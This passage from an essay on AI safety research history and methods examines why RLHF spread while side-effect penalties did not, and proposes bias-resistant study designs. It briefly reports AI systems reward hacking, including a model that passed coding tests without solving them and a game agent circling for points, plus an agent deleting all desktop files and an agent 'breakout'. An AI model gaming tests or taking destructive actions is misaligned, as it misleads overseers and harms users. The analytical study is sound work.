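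Companies did not build these penalties into the training of their chatbots, and some of the people who developed the penalties moved on to other topics. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the question in language-model agents by testing finished models. One test, ToolEmu, has a second language model imitate the agent's tools, so testers can observe dangerous actions without any damage. Other researchers have built software that blocks actions that are hard to undo.

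Concern about side effects is now part of commercial practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, warned that sending an email or deleting a file can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and told models to take extra care. In one example, an assistant asked to clean up a desktop deletes all the files. This closely resembles the example of the cleaning robot and the vase, but OpenAI's remedy was an instruction in English. *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says that agents are expected to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A historian could conclude that the work on side effects identified the problem successfully but that its proposed solution failed.

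Reward hacking also had little research behind it in 2016, but it became a practical problem much sooner. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that score well even when they aren't good, and the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model is partly a defence against this. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that had found ways to pass coding tests without solving the tasks. Companies had to deal with reward hacking because it made their products worse.

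Scalable oversight succeeded only in the sense the term had in 2016, when the problem was mainly that human judgements are expensive. RLHF's reward model addressed that problem well. Christiano and Amodei helped write both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 RLHF paper, so historians did not just invent the connection between the two. But the term now usually refers to tasks that are too hard for people to judge at all, and RLHF doesn't solve that problem.

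Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures, which continued to grow. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. Unsafe exploration was the fifth most common, and changing data distributions were the seventh. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes models that fail on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. Much of that work would also fit the 2016 description of distributional shift, so seventh place probably understates the amount of work on distributional shift.

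The review has no category for side effects. That doesn't show that nobody worked on them, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases for words such as "safe" and "robust" and left out forum posts and most preprints. Searching for "robust" would also have brought in many papers on ordinary statistical noise.

Safe exploration mattered less for early chatbots than its literature suggests, because a model that learns from text and human ratings can't cause a physical accident while it learns. Agents that act on real computers make the problem more relevant again, and the breakout by OpenAI's agents was roughly what this research was supposed to prevent.

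Companies' needs at the time fit the different fates of the five problems better than concrete framing or the amount of earlier research does. RLHF and defences against reward hacking improved products that companies were already building, while work on side effects, such as a penalty for breaking vases in a simulated room, did not. All five problems had concrete framing, so it can't explain the difference. The amount of earlier research doesn't explain it either, since reward hacking and side effects both started with little.

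Concrete framing might still have helped all five problems. Testing that would require similar problems that nobody had described so concretely, or that a less prominent group had described. Interpretability wasn't among the five but accounted for more than a quarter of the safety papers in the count from three leading conferences, so a problem didn't need a place in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to attract researchers. The paper has also remained influential as a classification. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) used its definitions to analyse real accidents and looked for aspects that they missed. Good framing may affect how people talk about a problem more than whether anyone adopts a solution.

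### Traits of the forgotten work

The research on side effects also helps in judging other explanations of RLHF's success. It is forgotten in the sense that no leading company made its penalties a standard part of training, although other researchers still cite it. It had at least three of the traits that people credit for RLHF's success.

| Trait | Forgotten work that had it | Enough for adoption? | Does it make adoption more likely? |
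|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical grounding | Side-effect penalties tested in simulated worlds | No, good evidence | Perhaps, weak evidence |
| Open tools | AI Safety Gridworlds | No, good evidence | Unknown |
| Vivid demonstrations | No well-documented case in AI safety | Unknown | Unknown |
| Position inside a laboratory | DeepMind's work on side effects, OpenAI's Safety Gym | No, good evidence | Probably, weak to moderate evidence |

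Empirical grounding means testing ideas on working systems. Researchers tested side-effect penalties in small grids, where an agent might push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out, and later in SafeLife, which has larger and more complicated worlds. Some of the penalties worked well there. The experiments showed whether a method worked for agents of that kind, but companies went on to build products from language models.

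The 2017 RLHF experiments also used games and simulated robots, so RLHF's developers had not simply picked a more realistic test. Their method happened to transfer more easily, because a person can compare two written answers as readily as two video clips. A penalty for unreachable states needs some way to represent the states, and a computer can list every state of a small grid but not of the internet.

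MIRI's failed programme had much less empirical grounding than RLHF, but this is only weak evidence that empirical grounding helps, because the two also differed in secrecy, staff and the difficulty of their goals. A fair comparison would need several theoretical and several experimental projects with similar aims, including some that have been forgotten.

DeepMind publicly released the code for AI Safety Gridworlds, and OpenAI did the same with Safety Gym, its benchmark for safe exploration. Free tools make it easier for students and other outsiders to take up a topic, as may have happened with Safety Gym. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose influential papers on each type of risk, and their examples for unsafe exploration included the paper that introduced Safety Gym. Open tools may therefore help a project get cited even if companies never use it.

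There is less evidence about adoption. OpenAI kept InstructGPT on its own computers, so an open product was clearly not necessary for adoption. SAPPHO found no relation between publication policy and commercial success, but chemical firms in the 1960s had little that resembled free software. Comparing safety benchmarks from the same year, some released with code and some without, would be more informative.

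RLHF had a memorable demonstration from the start. In 2017 people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in code but easy to recognise. Reward hacking had one too, in OpenAI's video of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Both are still familiar in the field, but they don't show that a memorable demonstration helps research to spread, because forgotten work may have had them too.

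People usually decide which demonstrations were memorable after the fact. A clip that thousands of people have watched in talks about a famous method will seem more vivid than a similar clip from an abandoned project, even if the two looked equally impressive when they were new. A striking demonstration can also precede a long decline. Perceptron research lost most of its funding within about a decade of its 1958 press event, although it was not safety research and neural networks eventually succeeded. To test whether successful projects had more memorable demonstrations, someone could show videos from safety papers of the same year to people who don't know which projects became famous.

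Position inside a laboratory is the most promising of the four traits but also the hardest to separate from others. A researcher at a leading company can use its models, work with its engineers and persuade the people who decide what goes into a product. This fits SAPPHO's finding about senior people, who had the authority to concentrate money and staff on an innovation. In the dataset of safety papers, those from frontier labs were almost twice as likely to be highly cited, though missing data could explain much of the gap.

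Working at DeepMind or OpenAI was still far from enough to make a safety project succeed. DeepMind employed several of the people who worked on side effects, and OpenAI built Safety Gym. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI when they proposed debate and iterated amplification, but neither method became a standard way to train chatbots. These projects came from the same companies as the successful work on RLHF, and some shared authors with it. A history of either company that followed only RLHF would make the company's research environment look more reliable than it was.

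### Being on time

Timing might explain more than any of these traits. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks, which depend on huge numbers of simple calculations that ordinary processors did slowly. Chips designed for video games did these calculations much faster, and networks that had seemed impractical for decades began to beat their rivals.

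The study of persistence somewhat supports this idea. Researchers whose work before 2013 was closer to deep learning published more afterwards than otherwise similar researchers whose work was slightly further from it. Bao and colleagues don't claim that closeness caused the difference. Still, few people had expected the shift to deep learning, so at least part of the advantage probably came from choosing a topic that later became popular.

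Language models may have helped RLHF become widely used, as video-game chips did for neural networks. By 2020 GPT-3 could do many useful things, but getting it to do them took skill. This gave companies a commercial reason to want models that followed instructions. Many researchers who had ignored alignment or told their students it was a waste of time became interested because the methods were now useful. Most of them were not especially worried about human extinction.

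This explanation is easier to test than the others because we can compare roughly the same idea at different dates. TAMER had one of RLHF's central ideas in 2008 but didn't lead to a widely used product, and RLHF became commercially important only after language models improved. Better methods explain part of the difference, but a researcher with the same motives and skill would have had far less chance of seeing their work adopted in 2008.

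The history of work on side effects supports the same conclusion. Researchers proposed the penalties when many people expected advanced AI to grow out of agents trained in simulated worlds. Language models came first, and a chatbot that only writes text can't break objects around it. Side effects became a practical concern again once companies gave the models tools that could send emails and delete files. The older methods didn't return in their original form, which suggests that an early idea can come at the wrong time to be adopted, even if people later return to the problem.

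*Small agents should know what their tools do* returned to the problem by training small agents on examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant when a task left it unclear. The problem has remained hard even as the need for a solution has grown, so timing alone can't explain what succeeds.

Timing also doesn't easily explain choices made at the same moment. SAPPHO's pairs were in the same markets and used similar technology, yet the winners understood users better than the losers did. In 2018 the same researchers could work on RLHF, debate or iterated amplification. One could answer that debate was too early, since it needs models that argue well, and Christiano later admitted that he had expected it to work with much smaller models. But it is easy to call any method that people haven't adopted yet "too early", including one that will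 never work.

Timing is a testable explanation only if researchers state in advance what conditions their method needs to succeed. Someone working on debate could name the tasks on which a model must be able to find flaws in another model's argument, and predict that debate will improve people's judgements once models can do this. If models reach that level and debate still doesn't help, bad timing is no longer a good explanation. The 2017 RLHF paper doesn't contain a similar prediction, which might have been that companies would adopt the method once they had language models that were capable but hard to direct.

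## Study designs that could correct the bias

A historian can still make the main decisions about a study before seeing its results, even though it is too late to add a prediction to the 2017 RLHF paper. These decisions include which projects to compare, which traits to look for and who should judge them. Researchers in medicine and social science have developed several ways to make them in advance.

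### What each design corrects

| Design | What it involves | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Comparing a success with a failure that had similar aims and dates | The absence of failures | The historian's choice of a convenient failure |
| Inception cohort | Following every project on a list made at the start | Survivorship bias from then on | Projects that never got onto the list |
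| Stratified random sample | Dividing a list into groups and drawing at random from each | The historian's choice of cases | Gaps in the list, and people who refuse to take part |
| Blind coding | Recording traits without knowing the outcome | Hindsight bias in judging the traits | Flattering descriptions that researchers wrote of their own work |
| Registered trait list | Publishing the traits and their definitions in advance | Stories fitted to the result afterwards | Traits that nobody thought to list |
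| Recorded predictions | Collecting forecasts before the results | False memories of what people expected | The reasons for success |

SAPPHO showed that matched pairs can work in practice, but its interviewers knew which product had succeeded, so it also needed blind coding. Matching also prevents a historian from testing the effect of whatever the paired cases share. If a historian pairs RLHF with debate because both came from OpenAI in the late 2010s, the comparison can't show whether working at OpenAI or starting in those years made a difference.

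Doctors often use inception cohorts, which include everyone diagnosed with a disease in a certain year. They follow the whole group because a study of only the people still alive ten years later would make the disease look milder than it is.

Registering the traits lets readers see how many the historian tested. With ten unrelated traits and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%.

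*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a registered plan to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four areas, including RLHF and interpretability, and have two people check each paper for five features. In a pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim, though with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and its results support the paper's own case for more independent checking, so the full study's second coder will be important.

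The full study should give base rates for the five features, but it won't show whether they help, because it doesn't compare successful papers with others.

None of the six designs deals with confounding, where a trait occurs alongside the real cause of success. If the projects with practical aims also had larger budgets, the budgets may explain their success. A funder could rule this out by assigning traits at random, but few researchers would agree to have choices such as whether to run experiments made for them at random.

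### Project Retrosight

Project Retrosight, a study of medical research, combined several of these designs. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) started from a list of 1,347 grants for research on heart disease and stroke. Funders in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had awarded the grants between 1989 and 1993, so the projects had at least 14 years to produce results.

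The team had the resources for fewer than 30 detailed case studies. They sent the lead researchers a short survey about the results of each grant, then sorted each country's grants into eight groups by size, type of research (basic or clinical) and apparent impact, and drew at random from each group. Of the 28 researchers they first selected, six declined, and three more case studies did not go ahead. After finding replacements and adding one case, the team had 29 projects, 15 basic and 14 clinical.

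The study team interviewed each project's lead researcher and often colleagues, competitors or users. It also read the original application where it could get it and analysed citations. A panel of nine people then rated every project from 0 to 9 on five kinds of benefit, spent two days discussing their largest disagreements and rated the projects again. The panel didn't see the lead researchers' own estimates of their impact, a sensible protection against bias from self-description.

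Wooding and colleagues combined the ratings into academic impact, which covers publications, training and further research, and wider impact, which covers policy, products, health and the economy. They then compared the projects with high and low impact and left out the middle group. Three traits stood out:

| Trait | Type of research | Type of impact | High-impact projects with the trait | Low-impact projects with the trait | p |
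|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with practitioners or patients | Clinical | Academic | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.03 |
| Contact with practitioners or patients | Clinical | Wider | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.17 |
| Had thought through how others could use the results | Clinical | Wider | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.05 |
| Clear clinical aim | Basic | Academic | 5 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 0.06 |
| Clear clinical aim | Basic | Wider | 5 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.18 |

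The last column shows the result of Fisher's exact test on the published counts, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the trait had nothing to do with impact. Only two of the five comparisons pass the 5% threshold (the second at 0.048), and none pass the 1% threshold that is more appropriate for five comparisons. The team also considered other traits and reported these as some of the clearest.

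The coders weren't blind either. Two researchers looked for common traits in the high-impact cases, and two others did the same for the low-impact cases. The team based its list of traits partly on what they found. It finalised the list before coding the other half of the cases, which helps, but didn't publish separate results for that half.

Hindsight could have affected how the traits were recorded. The evidence that researchers had thought about how others could use their results came partly from interviews 15 or more years after they applied for funding. Researchers whose work changed medical practice may well remember planning for that even if they didn't. The definition of contact with practitioners or patients also included contact that was relevant "to achieving impacts", so projects with more impact had more chances to qualify.

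Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that chance or unknown confounders could explain some of the differences. They dropped grant size from the analysis because the funders' records were sometimes wrong. They also avoided comparing countries, since each country had its own team of researchers.

The study may be most useful to historians of AI safety for deciding what counts as success. All 29 projects had some academic impact, but the amount of knowledge a project produced was almost unrelated to its effects on policy, health or the economy (correlations of 0.13, 0.12 and −0.05). With only 29 projects, the true correlation for policy could plausibly be nearly 0.5. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a well-cited safety paper has made anyone safer.

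### A working register of forecasts

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post a description of a study, and people who sign up predict what it will find. By June 2026 the site had 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP) from 2020 to 2024. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Before releasing these findings, DellaVigna and Vivalt posted their own study on the platform so that people could predict its results too (*Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, 2025).

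This is more encouraging than the test in which language-processing specialists did no better than chance at picking the better of two methods. But predicting the size of an effect is a different task from choosing between two publishable methods, and averaging many forecasts cancels out some individual errors.

Only 66 of the 100 projects had results. Some of the other 34 were probably still running, but researchers may have abandoned others because the treatment wasn't working. In that case, forecasters were even more over-optimistic than the analysis suggests.

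A register for safety research could collect forecasts on whether a method will beat a named alternative in a planned experiment, which would take months to settle, and on whether a leading AI company will use the method by 2031. A funder who sees a favourable adoption forecast may support the project and help the forecast come true, a problem that most experiments don't have. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcome date would avoid this.

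### A protocol for the 2015 grants

AI safety already has a suitable inception cohort. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran what it calls the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded it. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals.

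A historian would begin by settling which list of grants to use. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 grants, of which 32 were for research projects, one was for a research centre and four were for conferences or education. This list is better than the institute's later archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which gives a total of $6.5 million instead of the $7 million announced and may reflect later changes. The historian should also decide at this point whether to keep the five grants that weren't for research projects, since a one-day summit in Washington, for example, can't succeed in the same way as an algorithm.

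Success then needs a definition and a date. A project could count as successful if, by the end of 2025, at least one leading AI company had publicly reported using a method from it to train or test a model. The date makes a big difference. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, so a historian who had stopped in 2021 might have recorded RLHF as a minor topic. It also finds that research directions are more often absorbed into others than abandoned, so the definition should specify whether a method still counts when people use it under another name.

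Two grants show how hard it can be to apply such a definition. Christiano received one to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted without having to ask each time. This idea is close to RLHF, but the 2017 RLHF paper came from a different project with more people. Long Ouyang received one for software that works out what program a user wants from a few examples. He later became the first author of the InstructGPT paper, but that doesn't mean InstructGPT came from his 2015 project. A strict rule would count only methods from papers that acknowledge the grant, while a looser one would also count later work by the same people. The historian could register both rules and report the results of each.

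Next, coders would record each project's traits from the original proposal. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), finalists submitted up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, so each coder would read at most about 560 pages. But Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that only the summaries and technical abstracts of the winning proposals are public. Unless FLI and the researchers agree to release the rest, coders would have about 400 words per project.

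The traits need definitions that two strangers would apply in the same way. For example, "names a real-world system to which someone has already applied the method" is better than "practical". André Platzer's technical abstract would qualify because it mentions a safety analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that used his software, but the abstract from MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, which proposes toy models and formal foundations, would not. This trait would be a good one to register because it is a rough sign of contact with users, which Retrosight and SAPPHO both suggest is important.

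The coders should not know how the projects turned out. Researchers would have to remove names and institutions and recruit coders who don't follow AI safety, because a specialist could recognise MIRI's proposal from its long comparison with early rocket science. Afterwards, the coders could guess which projects had succeeded. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding may have failed, although they might also have recognised good proposals by their quality. Even blind coders would know that language models became important, which nobody could have known in 2015. A separate group who hadn't seen the coded traits would decide which projects met the definition of success.

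Blinding wouldn't correct for bias in how applicants described their own work. FLI limited the programme to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, so every applicant had a reason to describe their research that way. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after 18 months, it had become more concerned about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. A study of this cohort therefore couldn't show whether a stated concern for safety helps.

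The same review could serve as a recorded prediction, though a late one. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and the review called nine others promising. It mostly didn't name the projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. FLI's panel also ranked the finalists before the work began. If both organisations released these judgements, a historian could check whether the favourites did better than the rest.

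### What 37 projects could show

The last step is to compare the success rates of projects with and without each trait. Nobody has applied the definition yet, so the numbers here are assumptions: seven of the 37 projects succeeded, and 18 had the trait.

| Successes with the trait | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | p (two-sided Fisher test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 22% | 16% | 0.69 |
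| 5 of 7 | 28% | 11% | 0.23 |
| 6 of 7 | 33% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 7 of 7 | 39% | 0% | 0.003 |

The trait would pass the 5% threshold only if at least six of the seven successes had it. If six did, projects with the trait would have succeeded six times as often as the others. If the historian tested five traits and used a 1% threshold to allow for that, a trait would pass only if all seven successes had it.

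Very few traits are likely to raise a project's success rate from 5% to 33%. Given seven successes, the study would detect such a trait about three-quarters of the time. It would detect a trait that doubled the rate from 12.5% to 25% only about 22% of the time, although knowing about that trait would be very useful to a funder. Detecting that doubling 80% of the time would take roughly 330 projects.

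When a weaker trait did pass the significance threshold, the study would exaggerate its effect. The trait that doubles the success rate can pass only if, by chance, the sample shows a rate at least six times as high. Someone who read only the significant result would overestimate the trait's effect by a factor of about three.

Researchers also can't use the cohort to test some of the most interesting traits. FLI gave grants only to universities and other non-profit institutions, so the cohort offers no evidence on whether working inside an AI company helps. Open Philanthropy thought that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented as a result.

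The study would still be worth doing because it would require few resources. It would provide base rates for several traits and might refute some claims that a trait is necessary. But finding no differences would be very weak evidence that the traits don't matter.

### Larger samples coded by language models

A historian studying 330 or more projects would probably want language models to do most of the coding. The historian could draw the sample from the 2,328 conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, though these don't include projects that never led to a paper.

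A language model's training data may reveal how a project turned out, as it did for the old predictions that Claude graded. This outcome leakage would undo the blinding. Suppose that 500 of 2,000 papers succeeded and that half the papers in each group had a trait. The model codes the failures correctly, but because its training led it to rate the successful papers as impressive, it wrongly credits a fifth of the successes that lacked the trait. It would then report the trait in 60% of successes and 50% of failures. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 studies, so the historian would be very confident in a false finding, and adding more papers would increase that confidence.

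Choosing recent papers does not reliably prevent leakage. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that papers which language models remember better tend to have more citations, even among papers from 2024, most of which had at most two citations when the models' training data ended. This is probably because well-known authors and popular topics attract discussion straight away and citations later. A model could therefore identify a future success without having been trained on its citation count.

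Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. In one test in *ExAnte* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude used knowledge from after the cut-off date in about 87% of their answers when the prompt gave no cue about time. Instructions helped both models a lot on one set of questions but were ineffective on another task, where models kept naming influential papers published after the cut-off. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that leaks occur because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge belongs to which period. Its remedy is to have software check the claims behind an answer and use only those that pass. A similar rule for coding proposals would require the model to quote a sentence from the proposal to support each trait, and a program would confirm that the sentence appears there.

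Another remedy is to use a model trained only on text written before the projects began. Researchers have built some, but they tend to be small. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used central bank statements to compare modern models with readers that couldn't have known the outcomes, and concluded that the modern models remembered what happened next. Its results for the small models were too uncertain to show whether they remembered anything. A model trained only on text up to 2015 would also be far worse than a modern one at understanding a research proposal.

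A model's official cut-off date is only a rough guide to what it knows. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that the date doesn't show which documents the model trained on. It compared forecasts for periods before and after the cut-off, but the difference was too uncertain to show whether leakage had helped. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) preregistered its analysis, found signs of leakage in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and proposes adjusting scores to allow for it.

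Historians could also ask a model whether it recognises the papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten papers, and none recognised any. But a model that knew a quarter of all such papers would still recognise none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. *IdeaScientist* acknowledges that a model might also have absorbed a paper's ideas without remembering its title.

A better test would be to have the model code each proposal twice, once with its real title and authors and once with invented ones. If it assigned more traits to famous projects when the real names were visible, its coding would be drawing on its training data about them. Some proposals could still be identifiable from their content, so people who don't know the outcomes should also code a random sample.

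*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, is a good example of careful coding with models. Its author fixed the definitions before using Claude to help code 710 commitments. Claude repeated the work three times and coded 249 disputed cases again blind, and the author then settled every dispute by reading the texts. Two other models coded a sample of 50. But all three models came from Anthropic, and models with similar training data could agree because they memorized the same material. In a study of successful research, such agreement would not be evidence against leakage.

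### When successes are rare

If only 2% of safety projects succeed, a cohort of 37 will probably contain one success or none. The usual solution in medicine is a case-control study, which starts with all the known cases of a rare disease and compares them with a random sample of people who don't have it.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 projects succeeded, and that ten of the successes and 196 of the 980 failures had a trait. The odds of having the trait were 10 to 10 among the successes and 196 to 784 among the failures, so they were four times as high among the successes. If a historian examines all 20 successes but only 80 failures chosen at random, about 16 of those failures will have the trait and 64 won't, which gives about the same ratio. The historian would then study 100 projects in detail instead of 1,000. They would still need the full list of failures to draw from, and they couldn't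 learn the overall success rate from the sample.

Some searches for rare successes don't have such a list. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 leads on people who had acted against a severe threat a decade or more ahead, with little feedback on whether their actions were working. The leads came from internet searches, friends, colleagues and a bounty, and a researcher spent about half an hour on each. None of the cases was clearly as prescient as the physicist Leo Szilard's actions, which AI Impacts had studied before.

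AI Impacts wanted to know whether people had failed to solve problems in advance because their attempts didn't work or because nobody tried. That is the right question, but researchers can't answer it from a collection of remembered cases. AI Impacts was one of FLI's 37 grantees in 2015, so a study of all 37 would at least include its project whether or not anyone remembered it.

### When projects differ too much

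The FLI cohort includes research on the law of liability, automated trading and the theory of self-improving machines, which may be too different to compare meaningfully. Comparing only similar projects would help, as Retrosight did by analysing basic and clinical research separately, but it would leave even fewer than 37 projects. The historian could also define success more broadly, for example as use of the results by anyone outside the team, although "use" means something different for a legal theory and an algorithm.

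Funders can also find comparable projects among applications that scored close to the funding line. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who scored just above and just below the line when they applied for a major US National Institutes of Health grant between 1990 and 2005. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on everything the researchers measured, so who got funded was close to random.

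Narrowly losing raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system by about 13 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the losers' papers in the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

Survivorship bias could have produced this difference, since the weaker losers may have been the ones who left. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The remaining losers still did better than the remaining winners, so selection is less likely to explain the whole difference, although the study measured only citations.

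AI safety funders could use the same method to compare the last few projects they accepted with the first few they rejected. About eight of FLI's 37 projects were below the funding line before Open Philanthropy added money. Eight is too few for a useful comparison, but several funders could pool their records. They would learn how a grant affects a project and, with enough cases, whether grants help some kinds of project more than others.

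### When circumstances change

A trait that helped in 2015 may not help in 2026. FLI's applicants wrote their proposals before chatbots became useful, when a small team could still test its ideas on some of the best systems. Some lessons carry over, since the finding that successful innovators understand their users has held up in different industries forty years apart. Findings about a particular technology are more likely to go out of date.

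Comparing cohorts from different periods would help to separate the effects of a project's traits from those of its circumstances. A historian could use the 2015 grants to choose three or four traits, register them, and use them to predict which projects starting in 2026 will succeed by 2031. If projects with those traits then did no better than the rest, either the circumstances had changed or the original finding was a fluke. Even if the historian could not tell which, a funder would know to stop selecting for those traits.
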